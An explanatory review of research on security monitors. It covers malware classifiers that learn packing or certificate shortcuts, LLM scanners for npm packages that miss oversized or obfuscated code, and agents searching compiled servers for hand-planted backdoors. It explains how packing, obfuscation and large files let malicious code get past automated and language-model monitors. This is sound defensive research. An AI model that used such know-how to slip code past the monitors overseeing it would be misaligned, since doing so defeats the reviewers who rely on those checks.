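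Lu and colleagues measured how often models reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. They gave ten models 114 vulnerable functions and their fixes, along with related code from the same projects, and asked for a verdict and a root cause. GPT-5 compared each answer with a diagnosis that people had checked. Of 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 (30.3%) rested on wrong reasons. The share was 34.6% when the models had no hint and 26.1% when they were told which type of flaw to look for. GPT-5 sometimes misjudged the explanations, but its error rates in a manual check of 400 answers were low enough to change the overall figure by only one or two percentage points.

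The problem was worst among the smaller models. Without a hint, Llama 3.1 8B flagged more than 80% of the vulnerable functions but identified the actual flaw in fewer than 10%. Grok 4, one of the stronger models, gave wrong reasons for 30.5% of its correct verdicts. Every model gave correct reasoning for both versions in fewer than 30% of the pairs.

Walker's results for Opus 4.6 support the same conclusion. With the checking agent, 23.2% of the pairs counted as correct, but this fell to 16.1% when every flaw the model listed had to relate to the known one. The stricter figure may be too low, because some of the unrelated flaws it listed could have been real.

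Lu and colleagues then tested whether correct reasoning about a program would stay correct when the program was written differently. They took 100 small programs from Juliet, a standard collection of test programs for security tools, and removed comments and names that gave away the answer. They then applied 26 kinds of behaviour-preserving change, such as renaming variables and adding dead code, without touching the lines responsible for each flaw. Two people checked that every altered program behaved as before.

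The team used a version of F1 that counts a detection only if the model also gives the right cause. The average score across the ten models fell from 53.5% to 26.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 69% to 23%, but QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, fell only from 89% to 72%. When the question included the type of flaw, the average drop was 14.5 points instead of 27. Claude Sonnet 4 then improved slightly, from 51% to 58%, and its answers explicitly mentioned the inserted changes.

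All ten models predate the newest systems, and none could look up more code. In an exploratory test, Lu and colleagues let two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, search the repository for context. The agents scored 78% and 81% on the same measure, while Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 had scored between 29% and 50% on the real functions. The agents used newer models as well as more context, so the test does not show which made the difference.

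## Packed Windows programs and malware classifiers

Years before language models reviewed code, antivirus researchers found that their classifiers could reach correct verdicts for the wrong reasons. These systems classify Windows executables, which are program files containing machine instructions and data instead of source code. Many never run the file and use only its bytes and its headers, which describe the program's size, layout and origin. A packed program looks highly unnatural in this kind of analysis.

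### How packing works

A packer compresses or encrypts a finished program and stores the result in a new file with a short unpacking routine. When someone opens the file, the routine restores the original program in memory and starts it, as Bertrand Van Ouytsel, Given-Wilson and colleagues (2021) explain in *Analysis of Machine Learning Approaches to Packing Detection*. The program works as before, but anyone who examines the file without running it finds little more than the unpacking routine and a block of bytes that look random.

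The usual measure of this randomness is the entropy of the bytes:

H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

The sum runs over the 256 possible byte values, and p(v) is the share of the file's bytes with value v. H reaches its maximum of 8 bits when all values are equally common. It is about 5 bits when half of the bytes are zeros and the rest are spread evenly over the other values. Computing H only requires counting bytes, whereas cross-entropy requires a trained language model.

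Early packing detectors treated anything with more than about 7 bits of entropy per byte as packed. Qaiser, Tahir and colleagues (2026) point out in *ViPER* that this rule produces many false alarms, because compressed archives and media files also have high entropy.

Honest companies also pack their software, to make downloads smaller or to prevent copying. *When Malware is Packin' Heat* (Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of three million downloads in which 58% of malicious files and 54% of harmless ones used known packers. Qaiser and colleagues found packing in 76.2% of malicious files and 73.1% of harmless ones, counting installers as packed. Half of their 200,000 files were malware, so 51% of the packed files were malicious.

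Such percentages are rough because packers are hard to recognise. Qaiser and colleagues used a tool called Detect It Easy. In *Semantic Validation of Packer Identification Tools* (2026), that tool named the right packer for only 48.0% of packed samples, and none of the other tools tested reached 50%.

### How a classifier learns the wrong lesson

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on these 2,000 files (the numbers are invented):

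| | Packed | Not packed |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 900 | 100 |
| Harmless | 100 | 900 |

A classifier that labels every packed file malicious and every other file harmless gets 1,800 of the 2,000 files right, or 90%. It would do equally well on test files from the same collection, so the developer would have no reason to suspect a problem. But if a company with 10,000 harmless programs, half of them packed, installs it, the classifier will raise 5,000 false alarms. The same classifier's false positive rate would rise from 10% to 50%.

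Packing is also much easier to detect than malware, which makes the shortcut more likely. Qaiser and colleagues built a model that detects both from the same image of a file's bytes. Its AUROC was 0.995 for packing and 0.926 for malware.

Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) tested for the shortcut in *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge*. They trained two classifiers on about two million files. One used byte n-grams (short sequences of bytes), and the other was MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes. The test set had about 80,000 files, half harmless and half malicious, and they packed both kinds with UPX, a popular free packer. They also scanned the same files with four commercial antivirus products.

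| Detector | Harmless files flagged, original | Harmless files flagged, packed | Malware missed, original | Malware missed, packed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram classifier | 7.9% | 25.2% | 1.3% | 5.0% |
| MalConv | 9.3% | 31.9% | 2.8% | 7.8% |
| Antivirus 1 | 5.7% | 3.0% | 0.5% | 39.2% |
| Antivirus 2 | 0.6% | 0.7% | 35.1% | 43.5% |
| Antivirus 3 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 19.5% | 42.4% |
| Antivirus 4 | 6.2% | 6.6% | 8.1% | 4.8% |

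Packing roughly tripled the false positive rates of both learned classifiers. Fleshman and colleagues think this happened because most packed files in the training data were malicious. Neither classifier relied on packing alone, since each still correctly classified more than two thirds of the packed harmless files.

Three of the antivirus products instead missed more malware, probably because packing hid the byte patterns they searched for. The fourth may have unpacked the files before scanning them. If the team had packed only the malware, the learned classifiers would have seemed to handle packing well, because their extra false alarms would not have shown up.

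### The packers in the training data

Aghakhani and colleagues studied the shortcut in much more detail. They gathered 50,724 Windows programs from 2017: 33,681 packed malicious files, 12,647 packed harmless ones and 4,396 unpacked harmless ones. They identified the packed programs by running them and watching for unpacking, and by using tools that inspect the file. They also made 341,444 packed copies of these programs, using nine existing packers and one they wrote. They tried several types of classifier but mainly report results for random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees.

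In the first experiment, the classifier was trained only on packed malware and unpacked harmless files. On new files of these two kinds, it flagged 2.64% of the harmless files and missed 3.82% of the malware. When tested on packed harmless files, it flagged 23.40% of them, or nearly 3,000 programs.

Next, the team tested whether a classifier could identify which of the nine packers had produced a file. It did so with 99.99% precision and recall. They then trained classifiers on harmless files from four of the packers and malicious files from the other five, and tested them with the groups swapped, so that the harmless files came from the five and the malicious files from the four. Accuracy fell to between 0.01% and 12.57%, depending on how the packers were grouped. This was worse than the 50% expected from guessing because the classifiers had learned to recognise the packers.

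Including packed harmless files in the training data greatly reduced false positives on packed files. When the team used all nine packers equally for both kinds of file, the false positive rate on packed files fell from 99.76% with no packed harmless files in training to 16.03% when all the harmless training files were packed. But in a similar experiment with the original collection, the false positive rate on unpacked files rose from 3.18% to 16.24% as the share of unpacked files in training fell to zero.

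### What a packed file still reveals

A false positive rate of 16% is poor, but it would have been much worse if packing had hidden everything. To find out what remained visible, Aghakhani and colleagues trained and tested a separate classifier for each packer, so that none could use packing to tell harmless files from malicious ones. Depending on the packer, these classifiers flagged between 3.5% and 9.9% of harmless files and missed between 2.7% and 8.9% of malware.

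The packers scrambled the instructions but left other parts of the files readable. UPX, for example, keeps the name of one function from each software library that the original program used. Those names were enough to classify UPX-packed files with 89% accuracy. Several packers also preserve the Rich header, a record of the tools that built the program.

Such clues can separate malicious files from harmless ones without revealing what a program does. For most packers, the most useful header field was the amount of memory set aside for data with starting values. This amount was larger in malicious files than in harmless ones for five packers, and smaller for three others. The programs were largely the same across packers, so the direction of the difference depended on the packer.

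The team therefore tested how well a classifier would handle a packer it had not seen. They trained on eight packers and tested on the ninth:

| Packer left out of training | Harmless files flagged | Malware missed |
|---|---|---|
| Petite | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| MPRESS | 5.4% | 4.5% |
| Themida | 6.2% | 3.3% |
| PELock | 7.3% | 3.7% |
| UPX | 11.2% | 4.3% |
| Obsidium | 17.4% | 3.3% |
| tElock | 43.7% | 2.0% |
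| PECompact | 47.5% | 2.1% |
| kkrunchy | 83.1% | 2.5% |

The classifier did well with some unfamiliar packers because they preserved the same clues as the familiar ones. One important clue was the header of a CAB archive, a Microsoft format for compressed files, which was much more common in harmless programs. Another was the program's version information. The packer kkrunchy removes that information, so the harmless programs it packed lacked a feature the classifier used to recognize them.

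With real malware, the opposite error was more common. A classifier trained on the team's own packed copies missed about 42% of the packed malware in the original collection but flagged only 7.3% of the packed harmless files. Malware authors often write their own packers, so a classifier trained only on common ones may miss much of their malware.

The team wrote a packer that encrypts the whole program. A classifier was still right 73% of the time, mainly because harmless programs in the collection tended to be larger. Accuracy fell to 50% once the team removed file size and entropy and chose the remaining features from a balanced set. If packing hides everything, more training data cannot help a classifier that only inspects the file.

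### Commercial detectors and the labels they produce

In February 2019, Aghakhani and colleagues sent thousands of packed files to VirusTotal, a website that scans files with many antivirus products. They looked at six products that used machine learning and analyzed files without running them. These products flagged between 67% and 92% of the harmless packed files, depending on the product and packer.

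One product flagged 79.2% of the harmless files packed with Themida and 78.4% of the malicious ones. The two rates were within two percentage points of each other for every combination of product and packer, so the verdicts on packed files were about as informative as flagging files at random at the same rate. These are 2019 versions, and VirusTotal discourages using its service to compare products, but all six showed this pattern.

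Researchers often use VirusTotal verdicts to label their training data. If antivirus products flag a benign packed program, it may enter a dataset as malware, and a new classifier trained on that data will learn the same mistake. Testing on similarly labeled data will not reveal the error, because the false alarm will count as a correct detection.

Harmless files can also share an accidental feature, because many researchers collect them from a fresh installation of Windows for convenience. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (Raff and Nicholas, 2020) describes classifiers that learned to look for the words "Microsoft Windows" and treated programs from other companies as malware.

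### Why common packers do less damage than expected

In *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification*, Dambra, Han and colleagues (2023) found no significant correlation between the share of a malware family's files that were packed and the classifier's accuracy on that family. If packing hides a program's instructions, classifiers should do worse on families that are often packed. The study used 67,000 malicious files, 100 from each of 670 families. The correlation was 0.015 for detecting malware and 0.0001 for naming the right family.

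Dambra and colleagues give the same explanation as the 2020 study, that common packers leave parts of the file untouched. Their classifier relied more on byte sequences for packed files, where they made up 62% of total feature importance, compared with 49% for unpacked files. Sequences of machine instructions made up 8% for packed files and 23% for unpacked ones. Some packers also use such weak encryption that a distinctive sequence in the original becomes an equally distinctive sequence in the packed file.

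The team identified packers in 22% of the malicious files, but its tools could have missed custom packers, which may hide the most. The correlations also cover only accuracy on malware. A classifier can detect packed malware reliably and still raise many false alarms on packed harmless software, as the 2018 classifiers did.

Recognising leftover bytes may also work less well on new kinds of malware. The classifier that only inspected files was 81.5% accurate on malware families absent from its training data. A classifier that used records of what the programs did when run was 89.8% accurate on those families, although it was the less accurate of the two on familiar ones.

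### When packing no longer helps

Balancing the training data stops packing from predicting malice, but the classifier may learn another shortcut. Mohammed and Zhang (2026) tested this in *Beyond the Wrapper* with files from Aghakhani and colleagues' original collection. They built six training mixes, each with 4,396 packed malicious files and about as many harmless files. The packed share of the harmless files ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points.

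The researchers trained a neural network five times on each mix, and accuracy was above 90% every time. They then used a tool called TRUSTEE to build a small decision tree that imitated the network's classifications, and used the features in that tree to estimate which ones the network relied on. They looked in the files to see what those features were.

When none of the harmless files were packed, the top feature in four of the five runs was `QQSV`, which is how four common machine instructions appear when displayed as text. Compilers often produce this sequence. It appeared in 3,018 of the harmless files and in fewer than 400 of the malicious ones, where packing had usually scrambled it. The network had learned to treat readable compiler output as a sign that a file was harmless.

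When some harmless files were packed, the most important features were usually byte sequences from digital certificates, which identify the publisher of a signed program. Fragments of ordinary text, such as web addresses and installer messages, also ranked highly. Certificate bytes still ranked highest when every file was packed.

One run with 80% of the harmless files packed shows why this worked. The top certificate sequence in that run appeared in 66% of the harmless files and 3.5% of the malicious ones. A rule that labeled as malicious every file without that sequence would have been right about 81% of the time.

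A certificate is reasonable evidence that a program is benign, because most malware authors don't want to identify themselves. However, a file can contain certificate bytes without having a valid signature, and some malware, such as Stuxnet, has been validly signed. A classifier that relies on certificates will also be more likely to flag harmless programs whose authors didn't sign them.

Mohammed and Zhang found similar features with XGBoost, a classifier built from decision trees. On another dataset, EMBER, a single feature accounted for all or most of the importance in each run. The classifier may have used more features than this suggests, because TRUSTEE approximates it with a simple decision tree, and a tree that tests only one feature gives that feature all the importance.

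Another limitation is that the collection contains no unpacked malware, so in five of the six mixes every unpacked file was harmless. Only the last mix removed that clue completely. The researchers did not measure how many verdicts would change if they deleted the certificates, so the importance scores show what the classifiers probably used but not how much they depended on it.

*Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection* (Perasso, Lozza and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study, estimated how much different parts of a file influenced MalConv and another neural network. Program code had the most influence, roughly half of the total. But for harmless files, the unused space that compilers leave between sections accounted for 26% of the influence in one network and 41% in the other.

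### From packed files to source code

A malware classifier cannot read the instructions that a packer has scrambled unless the file is first unpacked. A language model reviewing obfuscated source code can usually still find the instructions in a readable, if awkward, form, although some of the code may be encoded. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, GPT-4.1 succeeded at translating obfuscated programs, which shows that a language model can often follow such code. An agent that inspects executables can also use tools to recover some of the information hidden from a fixed classifier.

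Malware classifiers and general language models also learn differently. The developer of a malware classifier can count the packed and unpacked files under each label and correct an imbalance. A general language model has probably learned what obfuscation suggests from a huge mixture of code and writing about code, including warnings that attackers use it. No one can easily count those examples, so they are much harder to rebalance. Developers can rebalance the labelled code used to fine-tune a monitor, and Huang and colleagues' results with unrelated functions and fixes showed how much the choice of harmless examples matters there.

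Source code has no exact equivalent of certificates and file headers, but a monitor may receive other information about where code came from. Datadog's system, for example, considers the author of each change. Such information can improve a monitor's verdicts even though it doesn't describe what the code does, so a monitor could again score well overall while being weak at analyzing the code itself.

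The 2018 test can be used on source code with almost no changes. A researcher can apply the same obfuscation to harmless and malicious programs, then check whether a monitor that still catches the malicious ones also raises more false alarms, for example on JavaScript obfuscated for legitimate reasons.

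## Malicious npm packages and language-model scanners

JavaScript programmers build much of their software from ready-made packages on npm, which holds more than 3.5 million. Anyone can publish there, and npm does not scan packages before publishing them, as Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* A package can include an install script, which runs on a programmer's computer as soon as they install the package. Attackers publish packages whose names resemble popular ones, or take over packages that people already trust. The package `event-stream` had 2 million weekly downloads when an attacker altered it to steal the keys to Bitcoin wallets.

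A scanner can't simply flag strange-looking code on npm, because a lot of honest code there looks strange. Here is a readable function:

```js
function totalPrice(price, taxRate) {
  // Add sales tax
  return price + price * taxRate;
}
```

Many developers run their code through a minifier, which shortens it so that web pages load faster:

```js
function t(n,r){return n+n*r}
```

Developers also use bundlers, which combine a package's own code with the packages it depends on. The resulting file can be several megabytes long, with only a small part specific to the package. Other developers obfuscate code they sell. *Breaking AppSec Myths* (2026), by the security software company JFrog, describes a spreadsheet company, univer.ai, that publishes its free packages in readable form and obfuscates the paid ones. JFrog found that most npm packages using one popular obfuscator showed no malicious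 behaviour.

In *Statically Detecting JavaScript Obfuscation and Minification Techniques in the Wild*, Moog, Demmel and colleagues found that 8.7% of the scripts in npm packages were minified or obfuscated, compared with between 29% and 73% of the scripts in several malicious collections. They conclude that these changes are "no indicator of maliciousness", but their figures support only the weaker claim that such changes are not enough to identify a malicious package. Suppose that one package in a thousand is malicious, and that half of the malicious packages and 9% of the harmless ones contain altered code. Among 100,000 packages, 50 malicious and about 9,000 harmless ones would contain it. A package with altered code would be about five times as likely to be malicious as the average package, yet more than 99% of the packages with altered code would be harmless.

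### Unfamiliar text takes up more tokens

Odd code poses another problem for language models because it takes more tokens to represent. Before a model processes code, a tokenizer divides it into tokens, using one for a character sequence that was common in the tokenizer's training text and several for a rare one. "Hello World" takes two tokens, while `_0x50e6`, a typical name in obfuscated code, takes six despite being shorter. In *CASHEWS*, Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues (2026) obfuscated a one-line program that prints a greeting, and it grew from 6 tokens to 790, about 132 times as many. Larger programs probably grow by a smaller factor, since a file needs some of the added decoding code only once.

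Every model has a context window, a limit on how many tokens it can process at once, often between 200,000 and 1 million. If a file doesn't fit, the scanner has to split it, cut it short or skip it. In June 2026, attackers compromised `ai-sdk-ollama`, a package with more than 100,000 weekly downloads, and stored their code as a list of 1.3 million numbers. The file was 4.5 megabytes, and scanners often skip files of that size.

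Earlier tests of language-model scanners may have missed this weakness because they left out large packages. Zahan, Burckhardt and colleagues (2024) tested SocketAI, a scanner that the security company Socket uses on npm, in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Detect npm Malicious Packages*. With GPT-4, it missed 90 of about 2,180 malicious packages and flagged three of 2,935 harmless ones. But to save money, the team had favoured small packages, generally those with at most 25 files or 175 kilobytes of code.

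Guo and colleagues later rebuilt SocketAI from its published description, ran it with GPT-4.1 mini, and tested it on 6,420 malicious package versions. The rebuilt version caught only 44%, though Socket's own version may do better. One reason was a limit of 20 files per package, which left some malicious files unread. SocketAI also has the model critique its own findings, and they say this step often led it to reject correct ones.

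### Misses on large files

In September 2026, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues presented CASHEWS, a program that rewrites JavaScript before a scanner reads it. All four researchers are affiliated with Socket, which sells this kind of scanning, supported the work and labelled the packages. Their dataset has 4,884 files from packages published between January 2025 and July 2026, half of them malicious. Most results concern the 512 files with more than 25,000 tokens, of which 166 were malicious and 346 harmless.

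The tests used three inexpensive models and two types of scanner. One scanner prompts the model once to rate how malicious a file is. The other, based on SocketAI, has the model write reports, criticise them and then produce a final one. In the table, "after" refers to results on files rewritten by CASHEWS. If a rewritten file was still too large, the scanner read its three most suspicious pieces. Coverage is the share of files the scanner could analyse.

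| Scanner and model | Coverage, before | Coverage, after | Malicious files missed, before | Malicious files missed, after | Harmless files flagged, before | Harmless files flagged, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt, GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | 100% | 36.7% | 21.1% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| Single prompt, GPT-5.6 Luna | 69.7% | 100% | 34.9% | 19.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Single prompt, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 69.7% | 100% | 34.3% | 15.7% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
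| Three stages, GPT-5 nano | 69.1% | 98.8% | 30.1% | 16.3% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Three stages, GPT-5.6 Luna | 85.7% | 99.4% | 28.3% | 20.5% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Three stages, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 69.1% | 100% | 40.4% | 22.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

The team counted skipped files as harmless because nobody could check them all by hand across npm. A malicious file could therefore be missed because the model misclassified it or because the model never received it. The study does not report how many skipped files were malicious, but its totals allow an estimate.

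With Luna and a single prompt, the scanner skipped about 155 of the 512 files, or 30%. If it skipped malicious and harmless files at the same rate, it skipped about 50 of the 166 malicious ones. It missed 58 in total, so it misjudged only about eight of the 116 it read, or 7%. The miss rate on smaller files, which it could read in full, suggests this estimate is about right. Luna missed about 178 malicious files across the whole dataset, and subtracting the 58 leaves about 120 misses among the 2,276 malicious files below 25,000 tokens, or 5%.

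The same calculation for each stage of preprocessing gives:

| Luna, single prompt | Original files | Rewritten files | Rewritten files, plus three pieces of those still too large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files skipped | 155 | 110 | 0 |
| Malicious files missed | 58 | 44 | 32 |
| Missed without being read (estimate) | 50 | 36 | 0 |
| Missed after at least a partial reading (estimate) | 8 | 8 | 32 |

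On this estimate, unread code accounted for 50 of the 58 original misses, or about 86%. Even at the 100% coverage in the final column, the model did not read everything. About 36 malicious files were still too large after rewriting, so the model read three pieces of each and caught only about 12 of the files. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues found that the harmful code was sometimes in a piece that ranked fourth or lower.

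The three-stage scanner's results are less favourable to the models. With Luna, it skipped only about 73 files, an estimated 24 of them malicious, but it missed 47 malicious files in total, so about half of its misses were files it had read. A model can fail to notice the harmful part of a large file even when the file fits in its context window.

### Rewriting code before review

CASHEWS rewrites a file in four steps:

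1. It decodes hidden text and code, repeating the process because one layer of encoding can conceal another.
2. It splits bundles into their original parts and extracts any programs stored as text.
3. It looks for operations an attacker might need, such as sending data or running commands, and keeps the code that could affect them.
4. It shortens very long names, lists and pieces of text.

The third step, slicing, could delete the malicious code by mistake, so CASHEWS leaves the code whole when it cannot analyse it safely. Slicing therefore took effect in only 27% of the large files. Shortening took effect in 92% and needed the least computation of any step.

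Decoding can change a verdict even when the original file was small enough for the model to read. One package was published as a Google Ads connector for n8n, a task-automation tool. Its main file had just over 8,000 tokens and stored its text in a scrambled table. DeepSeek V4 Flash, in the three-stage scanner, described it as "likely a legitimate commercial library for Google Ads" and wrote that the heavy obfuscation did not show clear malicious intent. After CASHEWS decoded the file, the model identified a function named `validateLicense` that sent licence credentials and information about the user's system to an outside address.

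DeepSeek's first answer was reasonable as a general rule, since companies do obfuscate commercial libraries. But a scanner that accepts obfuscation as normal has to work out what the code does, and DeepSeek could not do that until CASHEWS had decoded the code.

The team also compared verdicts on the same files before and after rewriting, apparently counting only files that a model could read both times. Across the three models with a single prompt, rewriting turned 27 misses into detections and 18 detections into misses, a net gain of nine detections. Total misses fell by about 46, so most of the improvement came from files that had previously been too large for a model to read.

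Rewriting made Luna miss more of the smaller malicious files, those below 25,000 tokens. Its misses rose from about 120 to about 164 with a single prompt, and from about 185 to about 285 with three stages. The scanner could already read these files, so rewriting must have removed useful evidence or made the code look less suspicious, but the study does not establish which. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues say CASHEWS is mainly for large files and that using it on every file would reduce accuracy and increase cost.

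CASHEWS reportedly lowers the cost of scanning large files by 34.6%, even after counting the cost of running it. That figure excludes the cost of reading files that scanners used to skip. Including those files nearly doubled Luna's token bill for the 512 files, from $6.26 to $12.07.

In an earlier study, *Leveraging Code Slicing for LLMs-based Malicious NPM Package Detection*, Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2025) used slicing without decoding. They traced how data moved from sensitive sources, such as stored passwords, to risky operations, and gave a small model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, only the code along those paths. This cut the median input from 3,594 tokens to 228. The model caught 72.9% of malicious packages from the slices, compared with 55.5% when it received the same packages in full, split into 500-token segments.

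But the method produced no slice for 44% of the malicious packages, partly because obfuscation hid the connections it needed to trace. Nguyen and colleagues left these packages out of the comparison. A scanner that passed them as harmless would catch about 1,059 of the 2,600 malicious packages, or 41%. The researchers recommend decoding obfuscated packages first or running them in an isolated environment to see what they do.

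Wyss, Tassio and colleagues, in *Evaluating LLM-Based Detection of Malicious Package Updates in npm*, reduced the input differently, by giving the model only what had changed since a package's previous version. To reduce trivial differences, they first minified both versions, which standardised the names and removed the comments, and then spread the code back over separate lines. About 17% of whole packages were too large for the GPT-4 models they used, compared with 1.5% of the condensed updates.

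### False alarms on harmless code

Noirot Ferrand and colleagues write that false alarms are common when harmless code shows signs of obfuscation. In their example, a model flagged the harmless package `@kittycad/lib` only because it contains some of its own code as encoded text. In an earlier, simpler test, Wyss and colleagues wrote a package update that decoded and ran a heavily obfuscated command. The command only printed a greeting, but GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash all called the update malicious.

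Yet in the CASHEWS experiments, the scanners flagged between 0% and 1.2% of the large harmless files before rewriting. Skipped files explain a little of the difference, because a scanner cannot flag a file it never reads. GPT-5 nano flagged about four of the 346 harmless files. If it read only 241 of them, its false-alarm rate on those was still only 1.7%.

A more likely explanation is that many of the harmless files were large because of bundling, not obfuscation. The study gives no separate false positive rate for obfuscated harmless files. If only ten of the 346 harmless files were heavily obfuscated, and a model flagged four of those and no other harmless files, its overall false positive rate would be 1.2%, but its rate on the obfuscated files would be 40%. The overall rate therefore doesn't show whether these models treat obfuscation as a sign of malice, as the malware classifiers did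 with packing.

Results from ordinary npm updates suggest that false alarms are rare and that obfuscation causes a large share of them. For nearly three months, Wyss and colleagues had GPT-4o review updates to popular packages as they came out. GPT-4o flagged seven of the 7,661 updates that changed code and fitted into its context window. Two were versions of a package whose obfuscated code checked whether users had paid for premium features. Four were versions of a fully obfuscated tool for downloading videos from social media, in which the researchers found nothing explicitly malicious. The seventh was a test script that uploaded a file and did not involve obfuscation.

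In a separate test on 2,000 typical updates, GPT-4o raised eight false alarms, GPT-4-Turbo 16 and Gemini 75. Seven of GPT-4o's eight were among the 1,000 packages chosen at random, and one was among the 1,000 that other packages used most. The popular packages may have appeared in the models' training data, which could explain the difference, but the study did not test this. Wyss and colleagues cite an estimate of 674,300 npm updates a month. At that volume, GPT-4o's rate of 0.4% would produce about 2,700 false alarms a month, and Gemini's rate about 25,000.

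The three models also caught all 209 malicious samples in the study. But 186 of the samples were obfuscated, including 163 from what seems to have been a single campaign, and the models often cited the obfuscation as evidence. Their perfect score therefore does little to show whether they could recognise what obfuscated malware does. They were not relying on obfuscation alone, because they also caught the 23 samples that were not obfuscated.

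Rewriting can even make a model rely more on appearance. CASHEWS could not decode one package, `regve`, because its hidden code was compressed as well as encoded, so it shortened the unreadable text instead. DeepSeek's score for how malicious the file was then rose from 0.3 to 0.9, although the shortened text revealed nothing more about the hidden code. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues say that shortening the long list of numbers in `ai-sdk-ollama` would be enough for a correct verdict, because a scanner would treat the visible obfuscation as malicious. By the same reasoning, a scanner would wrongly flag a harmless package that stored its code this way.

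Developers can also tell a model how to treat unusual code. SocketAI's prompt includes instructions not to report minified code as obfuscated and to score obfuscation and malice separately. Separate scores let the model record that code is hard to read without calling it malware. Zahan and colleagues did not test the scanner without these instructions, so it is unclear how much the instructions contributed to its low number of false alarms.

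### Malware that looks like an ordinary package

Most npm malware is not disguised. Guo and colleagues found that 80.3% of their malicious packages used none of the eight evasion techniques they looked for, including obfuscation. The share containing encoded text fell from 19.3% of malicious packages published up to 2020 to 2.3% of those from 2024 and 2025. Attackers may have little reason to hide their code, since npm publishes packages without scanning them.

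This change hurt detectors trained on older malware. One version of SAP, which relies on statistics such as the number of files of each type, caught 87% of the malicious packages from 2021 but only 39% of those from 2023. Malware had become simpler in the meantime. The average number of calls to sensitive functions, such as those that read files or contact other computers, fell from 12.5 to 6.8 per package. SAP also counted potentially dangerous terms and pieces of encoded text, but both were more common in the harmless packages, perhaps because those packages were popular and often large.

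Flagging every package that can do something dangerous doesn't solve the problem either. Packj, a tool that checks for sensitive functions, flagged 86% of the malicious packages with obfuscated text when it ran without executing the code. It also flagged about 86% of the harmless packages, so it did no better on obfuscated malware than flagging 86% of packages at random.

The best single detector was IntelGuard, which prompts a language model with descriptions of similar known attacks to check whether a package's behaviour fits its stated purpose. Using GPT-4.1 mini, it caught 93.8% of the malicious packages and flagged 1.5% of the harmless ones. The rebuilt SocketAI caught 44% with the same model. IntelGuard also caught more than 91% in every period from 2021 onward. But its descriptions came from more than 8,000 published reports on security threats, and the malicious packages in the benchmark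 were already public. Some of the reports may describe packages in the test, in which case these results would overstate how well IntelGuard detects new attacks.

In 21.2% of the malicious packages, the JavaScript files contained no malicious code. The attack was in the install script, sometimes as a single command in `package.json`, the file that lists a package's name, version and settings. Legitimate tools such as Husky and Prisma also use install scripts, so having one is weak evidence that a package is malicious. The CASHEWS dataset includes only malware with harmful code in a JavaScript file, so miss rates measured on it do not cover these attacks.

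## Backdoors in compiled programs

An npm scanner can read JavaScript as text, but most desktop programs, and the software inside routers and other devices, reach users only in compiled form. A compiler translates source code into machine code, the instructions that a processor carries out. It discards comments, layout and most names. It also rearranges the code to run faster, for example by copying a short function into every place that uses it.

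A decompiler works in the opposite direction, turning machine code back into something like C. For the fixed version of the `checksum` function shown earlier, it might produce this:

```c
int FUN_00101189(void *param_1, uint param_2) {
    char local_18[16];
    if (0x10 < param_2) return -1;
    memcpy(local_18, param_1, param_2);
    return FUN_00101160(local_18, param_2);
}
```

The decompiler made up every name except `memcpy`, which survives because it belongs to a shared library and the program has to refer to it by name. Text that the program uses while running, such as error messages and commands, usually survives too. The surviving names and text give a monitor a few strong clues, even though the programmer's own names are gone.

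### Two decompilers, two verdicts

Compilation discards information, and each decompiler fills the gaps by its own rules. Efe and Raina (2026) used these differences in *Multi-View Decompilation for LLM-Based Malware Classification* to show language models the same programs in two forms. They compiled 50 harmless utilities and 50 malicious programs, nearly all real malware, and ran each through two free decompilers, Ghidra and RetDec. Five inexpensive models judged every program five times. The table gives the models' average F1 scores.

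| Model | Ghidra | RetDec | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-35B | 79.5% | 66.7% | 78.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.0% | 81.0% | 88.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 92.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 75.0% | 73.4% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71.8% | 61.1% | 79.5% |

Flagging all 100 programs would score 66.7%. GPT-5.4 mini scored lower than that with RetDec because it missed so much malware. Missed malware was the main error throughout.

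Part of the difference between the two decompilers' results seems to come from how each tool writes the code. Qwen3 did much better with Ghidra, while Llama did better with RetDec. If the difference were only that one decompiler reveals more, every model should do better with the same one.

Seeing both versions helped four of the five models. The instructions were to flag a program if either version contained convincing evidence, so some of the gain may come from a lower threshold for flagging. Flash-Lite improved just as much with Ghidra alone, from 75.0% to 88.9%, when Efe and Raina gave it a list of suspicious behaviours to look for.

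Language models can also decompile programs. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (2026) tested this on 300 ordinary library functions and 287 with known vulnerabilities. The language models tended to invent code where older tools left visible gaps. A monitor could therefore judge code that isn't in the program, as in the restoration experiments by Wen and colleagues.

### Backdoors in real servers

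*We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, 2026) describes BinaryAudit, a benchmark that the software company Quesma built to test agents on compiled programs. The team added backdoors by hand to four open-source servers, then compiled them. The servers were lighttpd, which serves web pages; dnsmasq, which gives devices on a network their addresses; Dropbear, which handles remote logins; and Sozu, which spreads web traffic across several machines.

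The agents could use Ghidra and another free tool, Radare2. In most tasks, an agent had to give the address of the altered function, so guessing that a program was malicious was not enough. In a few tasks, it had to pick out the altered programs from a set of three.

Grabowski and colleagues did not heavily obfuscate the backdoors and expected a skilled human analyst to spot them fairly easily. Five of the 19 backdoor tasks are labeled "obfuscated", which seems to mean only that the team concealed some telltale text.

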